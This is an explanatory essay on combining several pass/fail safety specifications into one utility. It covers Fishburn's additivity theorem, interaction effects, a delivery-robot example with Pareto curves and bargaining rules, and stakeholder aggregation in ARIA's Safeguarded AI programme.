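Many procedures for rating people and products add up scores for separate criteria. In *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965), the decision theorist Peter Fishburn pointed out that these procedures often rely on an unstated assumption of independence. He defined this assumption in terms of gambles, and his *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970) gives a general version of the resulting theorem. If a person maximises expected utility, their utility is additive exactly when they are indifferent between any two lotteries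 with the same marginal distribution for each attribute.

A specification is either satisfied or violated, so these separate distributions give the same information as the satisfaction vector. An operator's utility is therefore additive exactly when the operator is indifferent between any two lotteries with the same satisfaction vector.

It is easy to see that additive utilities have this property, since the weighted sum above contains only the separate probabilities. For the converse, Fishburn needs only lotteries with two equally likely results. Let S be a pattern and i a specification outside it, and compare two coin tosses:

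- The first gives S together with i on heads, and the empty pattern on tails.
- The second gives S on heads, and i alone on tails.

Both tosses satisfy each specification with the same probability. If the tosses are equally good, then u(S ∪ {i}) + u(∅) = u(S) + u({i}). With u(∅) = 0, adding i to a pattern always raises its utility by u({i}). We can build any pattern by adding one specification at a time, so its utility is the sum of the utilities of its members.

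With two specifications, the only comparison to make is whether a coin toss between "both hold" and "neither holds" is as good as a coin toss between "only the first holds" and "only the second holds". With k specifications there are 2ᵏ − k − 1 comparisons, which is 4 for three specifications and 1,013 for ten.

Fishburn illustrated the test with income over two years. One gamble gives an even chance of $5,000 in both years or $100,000 in both. The other gives an even chance of $5,000 followed by $100,000, or the reverse. Each year's income has the same distribution under both gambles, but Fishburn suspected that many people would prefer the second, which guarantees one good year. He thought indifference between such gambles was more reasonable when the attributes are of different kinds.

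A failed test does not always mean that the specifications interact. Bleichrodt, Schmidt and Zank (2009) warn in *Additive Utility in Prospect Theory* that people often violate expected utility. They weight probabilities unevenly and mind losses more than gains of the same size, and either habit can change which of two coin tosses they choose. One safeguard is to measure the utilities of the two single-specification patterns as described above and check whether they lead to the same answer as the test. If they don't, no utility function fits all the operator's answers. Additivity does not depend on expected utility, however. *Subset Preferences in Linear and Nonlinear Utility Theory* derives additive and multiplicative forms under expected utility and under two more general theories, for outcomes that are subsets of a list of items, as satisfaction patterns are.

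### Two specifications and three routes

Let a be the utility of satisfying only the first specification and b the utility of satisfying only the second. With separate probabilities p₁ and p₂ and joint probability q, the expected utility is

q + a(p₁ − q) + b(p₂ − q) = ap₁ + bp₂ + (1 − a − b)q.

The last part is the interaction term, which is zero exactly when a + b = 1. The coin-toss test gives the same condition, because the two tosses have expected utilities of ½ and ½(a + b).

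For the delivery robot, the three routes have these expected utilities:

- A: 0.70 + 0.25a + 0.05b
- B: 0.70 + 0.05a + 0.25b
- C: 0.84

If a = b, routes A and B and all their mixtures score 0.70 + 0.30a. They beat route C when a is above 7/15 (about 0.467) and lose to it when a is below 7/15. An additive utility has a = 0.5, and the interaction coefficient at a = 7/15 is only 1/15, so a small departure from additivity can change the decision. Because expected utility is a single objective, choosing between A and B with a fair coin no longer has any advantage over taking A.

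Utilities are easy to find when violations carry monetary penalties. Suppose the operator pays €40 for a collision and €30 for a missed delivery, and wants to minimise the expected cost. The penalties add up, so utility is additive. The expected cost is €9.50 on route A, €11.50 on route B and €11.20 on route C, so A is best. Now suppose the contract caps the total penalty for a run at €50. The robot never violates both specifications on routes A and B, so their expected costs stay the same. On route C it always violates both or neither, so the expected cost falls to 0.16 · €50 = €8. This makes C the cheapest route, although the robot's behaviour and the penalty for a single violation are unchanged.

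With the cap, a is 0.4, b is 0.2 and the interaction coefficient is 0.4. An operator could not work out the expected cost from the satisfaction vectors alone.

### Complements and substitutes

Abdellaoui and Gonzales explain the sign of the interaction. If it is positive, the specifications are complements, and each is worth more when the other holds. If it is negative, they are substitutes. Writing q as p₁p₂ plus the covariance, we can see that correlation contributes

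(1 − a − b) · covariance

to the expected utility. With a = b = 0.4, for example, the A–B mixture would score about 0.825 and route C about 0.813 if the two specifications were independent. The actual covariances are −0.0225 and 0.1344, and the scores become 0.82 and 0.84.

At one extreme, a = b = 0 and the expected utility is the joint probability q. At the other, a = b = 1 and it is p₁ + p₂ − q, the probability that at least one specification holds. *Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets* compares such preferences with the ways machines fail. A series system fails if any component fails, whereas a parallel system fails only if all of them do. An engineer may find it easier to say which system a pair of specifications resembles than to compare imaginary lotteries.

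Economists have studied the same distinction for wealth and health. *A Good Sign for Multivariate Risk Taking* (Eeckhoudt, Rey and Schlesinger, 2006) calls a person correlation averse if they prefer a coin toss between losing some wealth and losing some health to one between losing both and losing neither. The paper traces the idea to Bruno de Finetti in 1952. For two specifications, being correlation averse means that a + b is greater than 1. *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions* brought the concept into economics in 1975 and shows that a person with an additive utility cannot be correlation averse, however cautious they are about each attribute separately.

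Eeckhoudt and colleagues do not claim that a rational person must be correlation averse. One person may think money is worth less to someone too ill to enjoy it, which makes wealth and health complements, while another may think it is worth more in illness because it can pay for care, which makes them substitutes. The evidence they cite is also mixed. Viscusi and Evans found in 1990 that wealth and health were complements in data on workplace injuries, but in 1991 they found that the two were nearly always substitutes for minor injuries. Whether even these familiar attributes are complements or substitutes therefore seems to depend on how serious the harm is, so a designer should not assume either for a whole class of specifications.

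### More than two specifications

With k specifications, the expected utility has one coefficient for each non-empty subset S:

E_σ(u) = Σ m(S) · Pr_σ(every specification in S holds).

The coefficient of a single specification is its utility alone. For a larger set S, m(S) is u(S) minus the coefficients of all smaller non-empty subsets of S. The formula works because a run with pattern T contributes m(S) for every subset S of T, and these coefficients add up to u(T).

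Suppose a user values any one of three specifications at 1/7, any two at 3/7 and all three at 1. Each single specification then has the coefficient 1/7, and each pair has 3/7 − 2/7 = 1/7. Subtracting the three single coefficients and the three pair coefficients from 1 gives the coefficient of the full set, 1 − 3/7 − 3/7 = 1/7. In this example, all seven coefficients are equal.

Some users may want to include interactions between pairs of specifications and ignore those among larger groups. Fishburn also proved that utility is a sum of terms for chosen groups of attributes, which may overlap, exactly when any two lotteries with the same joint distribution within each group are equally good. For three specifications and all pairs, we can test this condition with two lotteries that each have four equally likely patterns. One contains the patterns with an odd number of satisfied specifications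 (any single one, or all three), and the other contains those with an even number (any two, or none). Every pair of specifications has the same joint distribution in both lotteries. The user in the example prefers the first, with an expected utility of 10/28 against 9/28, and so needs the three-way term.

The multiplicative form is a compromise that needs far fewer numbers. It follows from a condition called mutual utility independence, under which preferences between lotteries over any group of specifications do not depend on whether the others hold. Let wᵢ be the utility of satisfying only specification i. Then there is a single number K such that, if K is not 0,

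1 + K · u(S) = the product of (1 + K · wᵢ) over all i in S.

The coefficient of a set with n members is Kⁿ⁻¹ times the product of their wᵢ. To find K, we apply the formula to the full set, whose utility is 1. If the wᵢ add up to less than 1, K is positive and the specifications are complements. If they add up to more than 1, K lies between −1 and 0 and they are substitutes. If they add up to exactly 1, K is 0 and the utility is additive. In the example, K is 7 and each added specification doubles 1 + K · u(S), which goes from 1 to 2, then 4, then 8.

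The table shows how many numbers a user has to supply once the best and worst patterns have utilities 1 and 0.

| Form | 2 specifications | 3 specifications | 10 specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Multiplicative | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Pairs only | 2 | 5 | 54 |
| General | 2 | 6 | 1,022 |

With two specifications, the multiplicative form fits every utility function for which satisfying more is always better. With three or more, it is restrictive because it gives every pair an interaction of the same sign. Suppose a robot should have a working light, have a working horn and reach the depot. The light and the horn are substitutes, since either will warn a pedestrian. But a warning and a delivery may be complements, and no single K can express both relationships.

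A user can get round this by treating the light and the horn as one group with its own utility function and then combining the group with the delivery. *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* (Keeney, 1976) reduces the number of conditions to check in such cases. If two overlapping groups are each utility independent of everything outside it, so are their union, their overlap and the parts that do not overlap. *A Fractional Hypercube Decomposition Theorem for Multiattribute Utility Functions* gives further forms between the additive and the general one, each with its own conditions.

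### Reasons to add

The best practical reason to use a simple form of utility function is that people have to supply the numbers. Keeney considers it "important, if not essential" to exploit independence when there are several attributes. Abdellaoui and Gonzales mention a study with 25 attributes. A general utility function over that many pass/fail specifications would have more than 33 million values. Abdellaoui and Gonzales also report that Keeney and Howard Raiffa, whose textbook made these methods standard, advised using only the additive and multiplicative forms when there are four or more attributes.

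But a user can often state a complicated utility function as a short rule. For example, "worth nothing if anyone is hurt, and otherwise the share of deliveries made" gives the value of every pattern, however many deliveries there are. The argument from simplicity therefore supports utilities that are easy to describe, of which additive ones are only the most obvious example.

Separable harms are a better justification, because the total harm is then the sum of the individual harms. If two customers are each waiting for a parcel, the harm one suffers from a missed delivery may not depend on whether the other's parcel arrives. The uncapped penalties in the contract are another example.

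Additivity can also be a good approximation when it isn't exactly true. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, a 1971 paper by Keeney, derives the additive form as a special case of more general ones and discusses how useful such forms are when their assumptions fail. For specifications, the approximation works best if violations are rare and seldom coincide. Let v₁ and v₂ be the probabilities of violating each specification and v₁₂ the probability of violating both. The expected loss, compared with a run that satisfies everything, is

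(1 − b)v₁ + (1 − a)v₂ − (1 − a − b)v₁₂.

Suppose a = b = 0.3, so that the interaction is considerable, and each specification is violated independently with probability 0.001. The first two terms add up to 0.0014, and the last is 0.0000004. Leaving out the last term changes the result by about 0.03%.

The weights in this approximation, 1 − b and 1 − a, measure the utility lost when one specification is violated and the other is satisfied. They can differ considerably from a and b, which measure the utility gained by satisfying one specification when the other is violated. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, the right weights are 0.9 for avoiding collisions and 0.4 for reaching the depot, a ratio of 2.25. Using a and b would give a ratio of 6. An analyst choosing weights for a reliable system should therefore ask how much utility is lost when only one specification is violated.

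### Where adding goes wrong

An additive score can be badly misleading if one violation ruins the whole run. For example, with ten specifications weighted 0.1 each, a strategy that satisfies all ten on 90% of its runs and none on the rest scores 0.9. So does a strategy that violates exactly one on every run. If the specifications are the steps of a landing procedure, the first strategy lands safely on 90% of its runs and the second never lands safely.

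Backup systems cause the opposite problem. Suppose a vehicle has two brakes, and losing one reduces utility by 0.001 while losing both reduces it by 1, so a = b = 0.999. Each brake fails with probability 0.001. The expected loss is about 0.000003 if the failures are independent, but 0.001, more than 300 times as high, if a common cause makes them always happen together. The satisfaction vector is (0.999, 0.999) in both cases, so any additive utility gives them the same value. Violations are as rare here as in the earlier approximation, but that approximation fails even when they are independent, because the loss from a double violation is 1,000 times the loss from a single one.

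Specifications can also overlap in meaning. Suppose someone adds a third specification, "deliver the parcel", which holds exactly when the robot reaches the depot, and gives all three equal weights. Routes A and B, which previously tied at 0.85, now score about 0.817 and 0.883. B ranks higher, despite having more collisions, only because delivery is counted twice. Weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 would restore the tie, so the problem comes from setting the weights without checking which violations coincide, not from adding utilities.

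Adding up utilities is justified for nested limits, provided that each weight measures only the additional harm of crossing that limit. For example, a robot with limits of 1 and 2 metres from people can keep both, only the 1-metre limit, or neither. If these results have utilities 1, a and 0, weights of a on the 1-metre limit and 1 − a on the 2-metre limit reproduce them. With many limits, a weighted sum can approximate any utility that depends on the robot's smallest distance from a person and never falls as that distance grows. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* describes a similar equivalence between utilities for a single quantity and probabilities of meeting a target, and shows that it can fail with several quantities.

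The coin-toss test itself may be unavailable when some patterns are impossible. Suppose three robots should finish at the same depot, and there is one specification for each pair of robots. If two of the specifications hold, so does the third, so a run satisfies none, one or all three. Every coin toss in the proof of Fishburn's theorem involves some pattern with exactly two, and nobody can be asked to compare impossible results. Fishburn's more general condition still applies: all possible lotteries with the same satisfaction vector must be equally good. Here it requires indifference between these two lotteries:

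- Exactly one specification holds, and each of the three is equally likely to be the one.
- All three hold with probability 1/3, and none holds otherwise.

Each specification has probability 1/3 in both. An operator who only benefits when all three robots meet would prefer the second. *Decomposition of Utility Functions on Subsets of Product Sets* finds that the standard theorem for additive and multiplicative forms likewise needs two extra conditions when some combinations cannot occur.

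### Equity and catastrophe

Researchers who study public risk have long asked whether joint failures deserve extra weight. Suppose an accident at a chemical plant endangers 100 people, and each person's survival is a separate specification. Under one policy, exactly one person dies, chosen at random. Under another, each person has an independent 1% risk of death. Both policies have the same satisfaction vector, with 0.99 for every person, and the same expected number of deaths. But under the second policy there is a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that two or more people do.

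In *Equity and Public Risk*, Keeney (1980) proves that a wish to balance risks between people leads to a preference for the second kind of policy. Suppose one person has a 0.2 risk of death and another has none. Then exactly one person dies with probability 0.2. If each instead has an independent risk of 0.1, exactly one dies with probability 0.18 and both die with probability 0.01. Let a be the utility of one survivor, where two survivors have utility 1 and none has 0. The unequal risks have an expected utility of 0.8 + 0.2a and the equal ones 0.81 + 0.18a, so the equal risks are better only if a is below 0.5. Someone who is averse to catastrophes prefers one certain death to an even chance of no deaths or two, which requires a above 0.5. The two attitudes therefore contradict each other, and an additive utility expresses neither because it sets a = 0.5.

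The contradiction depends on the risks being independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, point out that this assumption limits the contradiction's relevance to real catastrophes, and they work out when more correlation between two risks makes the total more catastrophic. For example, if the two people each have a risk of 0.1 but can never die together, the number of deaths has the same distribution as with the unequal risks, so the equal split does not make a double death more likely.

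In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, a 1982 reply to Keeney, most respondents were averse to catastrophe rather than inclined towards equity, at least for the kind of choice they faced. Rheinberger and Treich later reviewed studies from several fields in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. There is also a moral argument for a risk-neutral policy, which minimises the expected number of deaths, because every life counts the same however many others are lost on the same day. That argument supports adding up utilities when each specification protects a different person and the deaths are the only harm. It is weaker when a large accident does further damage, for example by overwhelming the hospitals that would have treated the survivors.

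### Computation does not require additivity

A model checker can maximise non-additive utilities. The reduction to absorbing states already separates runs by the specifications they satisfy, so we only have to give each absorbing state a reward equal to the utility of its pattern of satisfied specifications and maximise the expected reward. In the robot's linear program, the objective becomes y₁₂ + ay₁ + by₂. If satisfying an additional specification can lower the utility, each absorbing state must stand for an exact pattern, as it does for equality constraints.

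An operator can combine such an objective with thresholds. Similarly, for long-run average rewards, Chatterjee and colleagues use a linear program that maximises any weighted sum of expected rewards while enforcing both separate and joint thresholds.

Adding up utilities does not avoid the exponential growth in computation as the number of specifications increases. Deciding whether a strategy can reach each of k targets with probability 1 is PSPACE-hard. Such a strategy exists exactly when the largest possible sum of the k probabilities is k. Maximising an additive utility with equal weights would answer this question, so maximising it is also PSPACE-hard.

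Additive utilities take less computation only when the strategy is already fixed. Each specification then needs just its own automaton. Twenty safety specifications need twenty products, each with two copies of the model, whereas computing the probability of every pattern of satisfied and violated specifications may take a single product with up to 2²⁰ copies, or about a million. Simulation avoids this difference, because each run shows which specifications it satisfied, and we can look up the utility of that pattern and average over the runs. This estimate needs one confidence interval per strategy, while estimating the probabilities separately needs one for each specification.

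## Choosing one point on the Pareto curve

The Pareto curve narrows down the strategies worth considering, but an operator still has to choose one of them. For the delivery robot, the curve is the segment from route A's vector (0.95, 0.75) to route B's vector (0.75, 0.95). The first number is the probability of avoiding collisions, and the second is the probability of reaching the depot. The table shows the result of applying five decision rules.

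| Rule | With randomization | Pure routes only |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the weighted sum with weights (0.6, 0.4) | A: (0.95, 0.75) | A: (0.95, 0.75) |
| Give the first specification priority | A: (0.95, 0.75) | A: (0.95, 0.75) |
| Maximise the smaller probability | (0.85, 0.85) | C: (0.84, 0.84) |
| Require at least 0.88 for the first, then maximise the second | (0.88, 0.82) | A: (0.95, 0.75) |
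| Maximise the Nash bargaining product with fallback (0.70, 0.60) | (0.90, 0.80) | A: (0.95, 0.75) |

The weighted sum is 0.87 for route A, 0.83 for B and 0.84 for C. The priority rule maximises the probability of avoiding collisions and uses the other specification only to break ties. Under the threshold rule, the robot takes route A with probability 0.65 and route B otherwise. Without randomization, the robot must take route A, the only route that meets the threshold of 0.88, and the probability of reaching the depot falls from 0.82 to 0.75.

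### Bargaining from a fallback

The last rule comes from John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining. Suppose the robot needs the consent of a town council, which cares only about collisions, and a shop, which cares only about deliveries. If they can't agree, an older robot with the satisfaction vector (0.70, 0.60) stays in service. Nash's solution maximises the product of what the two parties gain over this fallback:

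(p₁ − 0.70) · (p₂ − 0.60).

If the robot takes route A with probability p and route B otherwise, the product is (0.05 + 0.2p)(0.35 − 0.2p). The two factors always add up to 0.40, so the product is largest when both are 0.20, at p = 0.75. This gives the vector (0.90, 0.80) and a product of 0.04. The best pure route, A, gives 0.25 · 0.15 = 0.0375.

The solution depends on the fallback. If the older robot reached the depot with probability 0.70 instead of 0.60, the solution would move to (0.85, 0.85), because the shop would have less to lose from a failed negotiation. Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that each party therefore has a reason to exaggerate its fallback.

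*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) compares Nash's solution with two alternatives. The egalitarian solution maximises the smallest gain. For the robot it also gives (0.90, 0.80), but only because one party's loss along the curve always equals the other's gain. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get. The largest gains here are 0.25 for the council and 0.35 for the shop, and each party gets two thirds of its own at about (0.867, 0.833).

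The choice among these solutions depends on which principles a fair agreement should satisfy. One is that the result should not depend on the units in which a party measures its utility. If we double all the shop's utilities, Nash's solution stays the same, because the product doubles everywhere, but the egalitarian solution moves to route A, where the council gains 0.25 and the shop now gains 0.30. Mandal and Gan (2022), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, propose four axioms for fair objectives and prove that only the Nash product satisfies all of them. This is a strong argument for the Nash product for anyone who accepts the axioms, but someone who thinks the parties' gains are comparable may not want a rule that ignores their size.

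*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* also describes a drawback of ignoring units. Nash's solution gives a smaller share to a party that dislikes risk. If two people divide a pie, and one has utility x for a share x while the other has utility √(1 − x) for the rest, the product of their utilities is largest at x = 2/3, so the risk-averse person gets only a third. This can't happen between the council and the shop, because each distinguishes only two outcomes, so its expected utility is linear in the probability of the better one.

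### When a rule needs randomization

If a rule is linear in the probabilities, some pure strategy is optimal, because a mixture's weighted sum is an average of the weighted sums of its parts. The priority rule also has an optimal pure strategy. The vectors with the highest first probability form a face of the polytope of satisfaction vectors, and some vertex of that face maximises the second probability and is attained by a pure strategy.

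The other three rules can require randomization. The smaller of the two probabilities is 0.75 for both route A and route B, but 0.85 when a fair coin toss decides between them. A threshold cuts the segment between A and B, creating a new corner at (0.88, 0.82) that no pure route attains. The Nash product is higher when gains are balanced, so a mixture can have a larger product than either of the routes it combines.

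The same weights can lead to different choices depending on how we assign them. The generalised Gini welfare function gives the largest weight to the smallest probability. With weights 0.6 and 0.4, routes A and B both score 0.6 · 0.75 + 0.4 · 0.95 = 0.83, route C scores 0.84 and the fair coin toss scores 0.85. Route A was best when the first specification always had weight 0.6. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) trains neural networks with this function and shows that randomized strategies can be fairer than deterministic ones.

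However, nonlinear rules don't always require randomisation. An operator who wanted to maximise the larger of the two probabilities could take route A or B. In the three-action MDP of Etessami and colleagues, the pure action with the vector (0.5, 0.5) maximises the smaller probability and, if the fallback is (0, 0), the Nash product.

With randomization, every point on the Pareto curve maximises some weighted sum, but Critch notes that weights may determine only an edge of the curve rather than a single point. For the robot, equal weights make the whole segment optimal, so they don't determine how the council and the shop should share the gains. If the older robot avoided collisions with probability 0.80 instead of 0.70, the council would reject part of the segment as worse than its fallback. Critch suggests adjusting the utilities slightly so that the edge becomes curved and each choice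 of weights leads to a single point.

A more direct method is to put the rule into the optimisation. To maximise the smaller probability, we add a variable z to the linear program, require both probabilities to be at least z, and maximise z. For Nash's solution, we maximise log(p₁ − 0.70) + log(p₂ − 0.60), which is a convex optimisation problem with the same linear constraints. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that ordinary value iteration does not work with nonlinear rules. Value iteration chooses the best action in each state separately, but the fairest action in one state may depend on which objectives gain in other states.

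### Fair on average or fair on each run

All five rules use probabilities, which are averages over runs. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) argue that a strategy can count as fair on average even if it is unfair on every run. In their example, one strategy gives two users the rewards (1, 0) or (0, 1), each with probability 0.5. Another always gives each user slightly less than 0.5. They measure fairness by Nash welfare, which for two users is the square root of the product of their rewards. The average rewards under the first strategy have a Nash welfare of 0.5, but the Nash welfare of each run is 0. Fan and colleagues therefore maximise the expected welfare of a run, which favours the second strategy.

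For specifications, this change leads back to joint satisfaction. On any run, each specification contributes 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't, so the product and the minimum of the contributions are both 1 if all the specifications hold and 0 otherwise. The expected value of either is therefore the joint probability. An operator who maximises it chooses route C, with 0.84, over the coin toss, with 0.70. Maximising the product of the separate probabilities would instead favour the coin toss, with 0.7225 against 0.7056 for route C.

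Fan and colleagues also prove that the expected Nash welfare is hard to approximate closely in general. They build an MDP in which each state offers an item and each action gives it to one of the users, so finding a good strategy would solve a known hard problem about dividing indivisible goods. The Nash welfare of the expected rewards doesn't have this difficulty, because a randomized strategy can in effect divide an item by giving each user a chance of getting it.

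### Harsanyi and Diamond on fair chances

Maximising the smaller probability conflicts with expected utility theory. An operator who follows this rule is indifferent between routes A and B, since the smaller probability is 0.75 for both. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition requires the operator to remain indifferent when we mix each route with the same option in the same proportions. If we mix each half-and-half with A, route A is unchanged and route B becomes the fair coin toss between the two. But the operator strictly prefers the coin toss, since its smaller probability is 0.85.

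More generally, the expected utility of a mixture is the average of the expected utilities of its parts, so no fixed utility function over satisfaction patterns can rank a mixture strictly above both parts. The threshold rule and Nash's solution both rank a mixture that way for the robot, so neither can be maximising the expected value of such a function. The priority rule can't be either, because it treats any increase in the first probability as more important than any increase in the second, which would make some lotteries infinitely better than others. On the robot's curve, however, any weight above 0.5 on the first specification leads to the same choice as the priority rule.

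Whether this conflict counts against the rules is part of an old dispute about social choice. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued that society should maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. He assumed that each person maximises expected utility, that society's preferences also satisfy the conditions of expected utility theory, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone is. The social value of a strategy then depends only on the list of individual expected utilities, by the last assumption. If we toss a coin between two strategies, the new list is the average of the two lists, and the new social value must be the average of the two values. Only a weighted sum, possibly plus a constant, behaves this way. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*,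 credit Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for adding up well-being, a step that earlier utilitarians had taken for granted.

In a comment on Harsanyi's paper, Peter Diamond (1967) rejected the assumption that society's preferences must satisfy independence. He considered a choice between giving a benefit to one person for certain and tossing a coin to decide which of two people gets it. Under Harsanyi's theory, the options are equally good if the two people count equally. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second person a fair chance. For the robot, if the council and the shop count equally, route A, route B and the coin toss all have a weighted sum of 0.85, so only an argument like Diamond's favours the toss.

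The dispute is about whether a condition that makes sense for individuals also applies to groups. Harsanyi held that society should be at least as rational as its members. *Fairness and utilitarianism without independence* argues in reply that conditions on social decisions should come from social norms, such as fairness, rather than individual behaviour.

A common objection to Diamond is that valuing a fair chance leads to inconsistent behaviour. Suppose the coin selects route A. The shop's probability is now 0.75, so an operator who applies the rule afresh would prefer another toss to going ahead, and would do so after every toss. Diamond's defenders can answer that the shop has already had its chance, and that a fair procedure includes accepting the result. This is reasonable, but it makes the value of an outcome depend on how it came about. We could then restore expected utility by treating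 "no delivery after a fair toss" and "no delivery without one" as different outcomes, although satisfaction patterns alone don't distinguish them.

Diamond's argument is strongest when the loser would otherwise have no chance, as in the two-state example, where every pure strategy satisfies one specification and never the other. It is weaker for route A, where the shop already has a probability of 0.75. The argument doesn't apply if both specifications matter to the same person, because then there is nobody to treat unfairly. That person might still have reason to maximise the smaller probability if they don't know how much weight each specification deserves. Over all weights that add up to 1, the lowest weighted sum of p₁ and p₂ is the smaller of the two, so the coin toss guarantees a weighted sum of at least 0.85 whatever the right weights are.

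### Adding across specifications and across people

Harsanyi's theorem is about adding up the utilities of different people, whereas Fishburn's theorem, in the previous section, is about adding up the value of different specifications for one person. *Harsanyi's trick* similarly separates additivity of value across people from additivity across components that can be ranked independently of one another, and either can hold without the other.

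If each party cares about only one specification, its expected utility is the probability of satisfying that specification, up to the choice of zero and unit. Any rule based on the parties' expected utilities therefore needs only the satisfaction vector and can ignore interactions between specifications. *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare* (2022) studies a setting of this kind, where each agent has its own specification and welfare is the average of the agents' satisfaction probabilities. (In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. This is different from Nash's bargaining solution.) *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* (2023) contrasts maximising the sum of the agents' results with minimising the difference between them. For the robot, the second criterion alone can't distinguish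 the coin toss from route C, because the difference is 0 for both.

Correlation matters once one party cares about both specifications. Suppose the shop counts a delivery only if there was no collision. Its expected utility is then the joint probability, which is 0.70 on routes A and B and 0.84 on route C. With equal weights for the council and the shop, routes A, B and C score 0.825, 0.725 and 0.84, so C is best. Harsanyi's assumptions still justify adding utilities across parties, but the result is no longer additive across specifications.

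The bargaining outcome also changes. Suppose the older robot never collides on a run in which it delivers a parcel, so the fallback is still (0.70, 0.60). If the robot takes route C with probability c and route A otherwise, the Nash product is (0.25 − 0.11c)(0.10 + 0.14c). It is largest when c is about 0.78, which gives the council 0.864 and the shop 0.809. Route B had a quarter of the deliveries in the original agreement but now gets none, because A is better for the council and no worse for the shop.

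### Parties with different beliefs

So far, the parties have agreed on the MDP's transition probabilities. Critch considers Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake but have different beliefs about the robot's environment. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensor, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green.

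They can agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. Each expects 0.9 · 30 = 27 from this agreement, compared with 20 from dividing the cake equally. But a robot that looks at the cake first and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't carry it out. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot divides the cake whatever the colour. If her weight is outside this range, it gives the whole cake to the same person each time. Critch proves that every such robot, including one that breaks ties according to the colour, is worse than the agreement for at least one of them.

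To carry out the agreement, the robot must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to each observation it makes. With equal initial weights, seeing red changes the ratio from 1:1 to 9:1, and the robot gives the cake to Alice. Critch proves that every Pareto-optimal strategy works this way. Such a strategy uses each party's own beliefs to estimate that party's utility, and over time it gives more weight to the party that predicted the observations better. If the parties have the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theory. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* develops the idea further and tests a simple agent of this kind.

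The apparent gains can be misleading. Suppose the council is 90% sure that the delivery robot's sensor will report a wet road, and the shop is 90% sure that it will report a dry one. The report doesn't affect what happens on the routes. If the robot takes route A when the report is "wet" and route B when it is "dry", the council and the shop each expect a probability of 0.93 for their own specification. These add up to 1.86, although no strategy has a sum above 1.70. If the true probability of "wet" is r, the actual vector is (0.75 + 0.2r, 0.95 − 0.2r), which lies on the ordinary Pareto curve. The parties have bet on the sensor's report, and at least one of them is too optimistic about its own specification.

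Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, a party that learns about the other's evidence may change its mind, and the bet may disappear. An operator should therefore encourage the parties to share evidence before building their disagreements into a strategy. Anyone who runs a model checker on a single MDP for all parties assumes that they have already settled these disagreements.

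### Stakeholders in the Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme planned to fund work on these choices. Dalrymple's call for proposals of October 2024 offered £3.4m for two to six teams over up to 18 months. The teams would develop tools to help representative groups deliberate on safety specifications and acceptable risk thresholds, and bargaining solutions for cases where stakeholders' goals and risk tolerances were irreconcilable. Possible projects included exploring the Pareto curve and finding a strategy that implements the bargaining solution, and developing ways to combine "reach this, avoid that" specifications into a single score for each run.

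Another suggestion was to find out which societal risk curves the public would accept. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation use such curves to show how often accidents with at least a given number of deaths may occur. Unlike separate survival probabilities, a risk curve can distinguish many small accidents from a few large ones with the same expected number of deaths.

ARIA chose six teams. Markus Brill leads one on aggregating safety preferences, and Aviv Ovadya leads one on deliberation about AI specifications. The other four work on AI that follows the law, formal models of society, the governance of AI research organisations, and ways of verifying safety without revealing private data.

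Much of this plan survives in Ammann's 2026 thesis, at least as a set of research questions. The thesis still includes deliberation over specifications and acceptable risks, and work on quantitative bargaining solutions, which now covers cases where information about people's preferences is incomplete. Its part on stakeholders no longer mentions the Pareto curve or societal risk curves, but refers readers to the 2024 call for details. The £18m for the cancelled machine-learning work, which would have trained strategies to meet the resulting specifications, now goes to tools for modelling and verification. The programme also no longer expects timely international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". These two changes leave the work on stakeholders' preferences less directly connected to the systems it was meant to govern.

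Stakeholders could choose the thresholds together. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose using median-based rules to combine people's minimum thresholds, and describe the joint choice of metrics and thresholds as an open problem. Whether the median thresholds are achievable together depends on the number of specifications. With two specifications and an odd number of stakeholders, they are achievable whenever each stakeholder's own thresholds are. More than half of the stakeholders ask for at least the first median and more than half ask for at least the second, so at least one stakeholder asks for at least both.

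With three specifications, the median of the stakeholders' demands may be unachievable. Suppose a server can answer only two of its three clients on each run, so the three clients' probabilities of being answered add up to at most 2. If three stakeholders each demand 0.9 for a different pair of clients and nothing for the remaining one, each stakeholder's demands are achievable on their own. But the median demand is 0.9 for every client, which would require a sum of 2.7.

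*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), which Brill also co-wrote, proposes a method for deciding which options a society should consent to. It starts from three reasons to reject an option: too few people approve of it, it disproportionately burdens a minority, or a clearly better option exists. To protect minorities, the method lets a group with a share s of the voters block an option if all its members disapprove of it and all prefer more than a share 1 − s of the available options to it.

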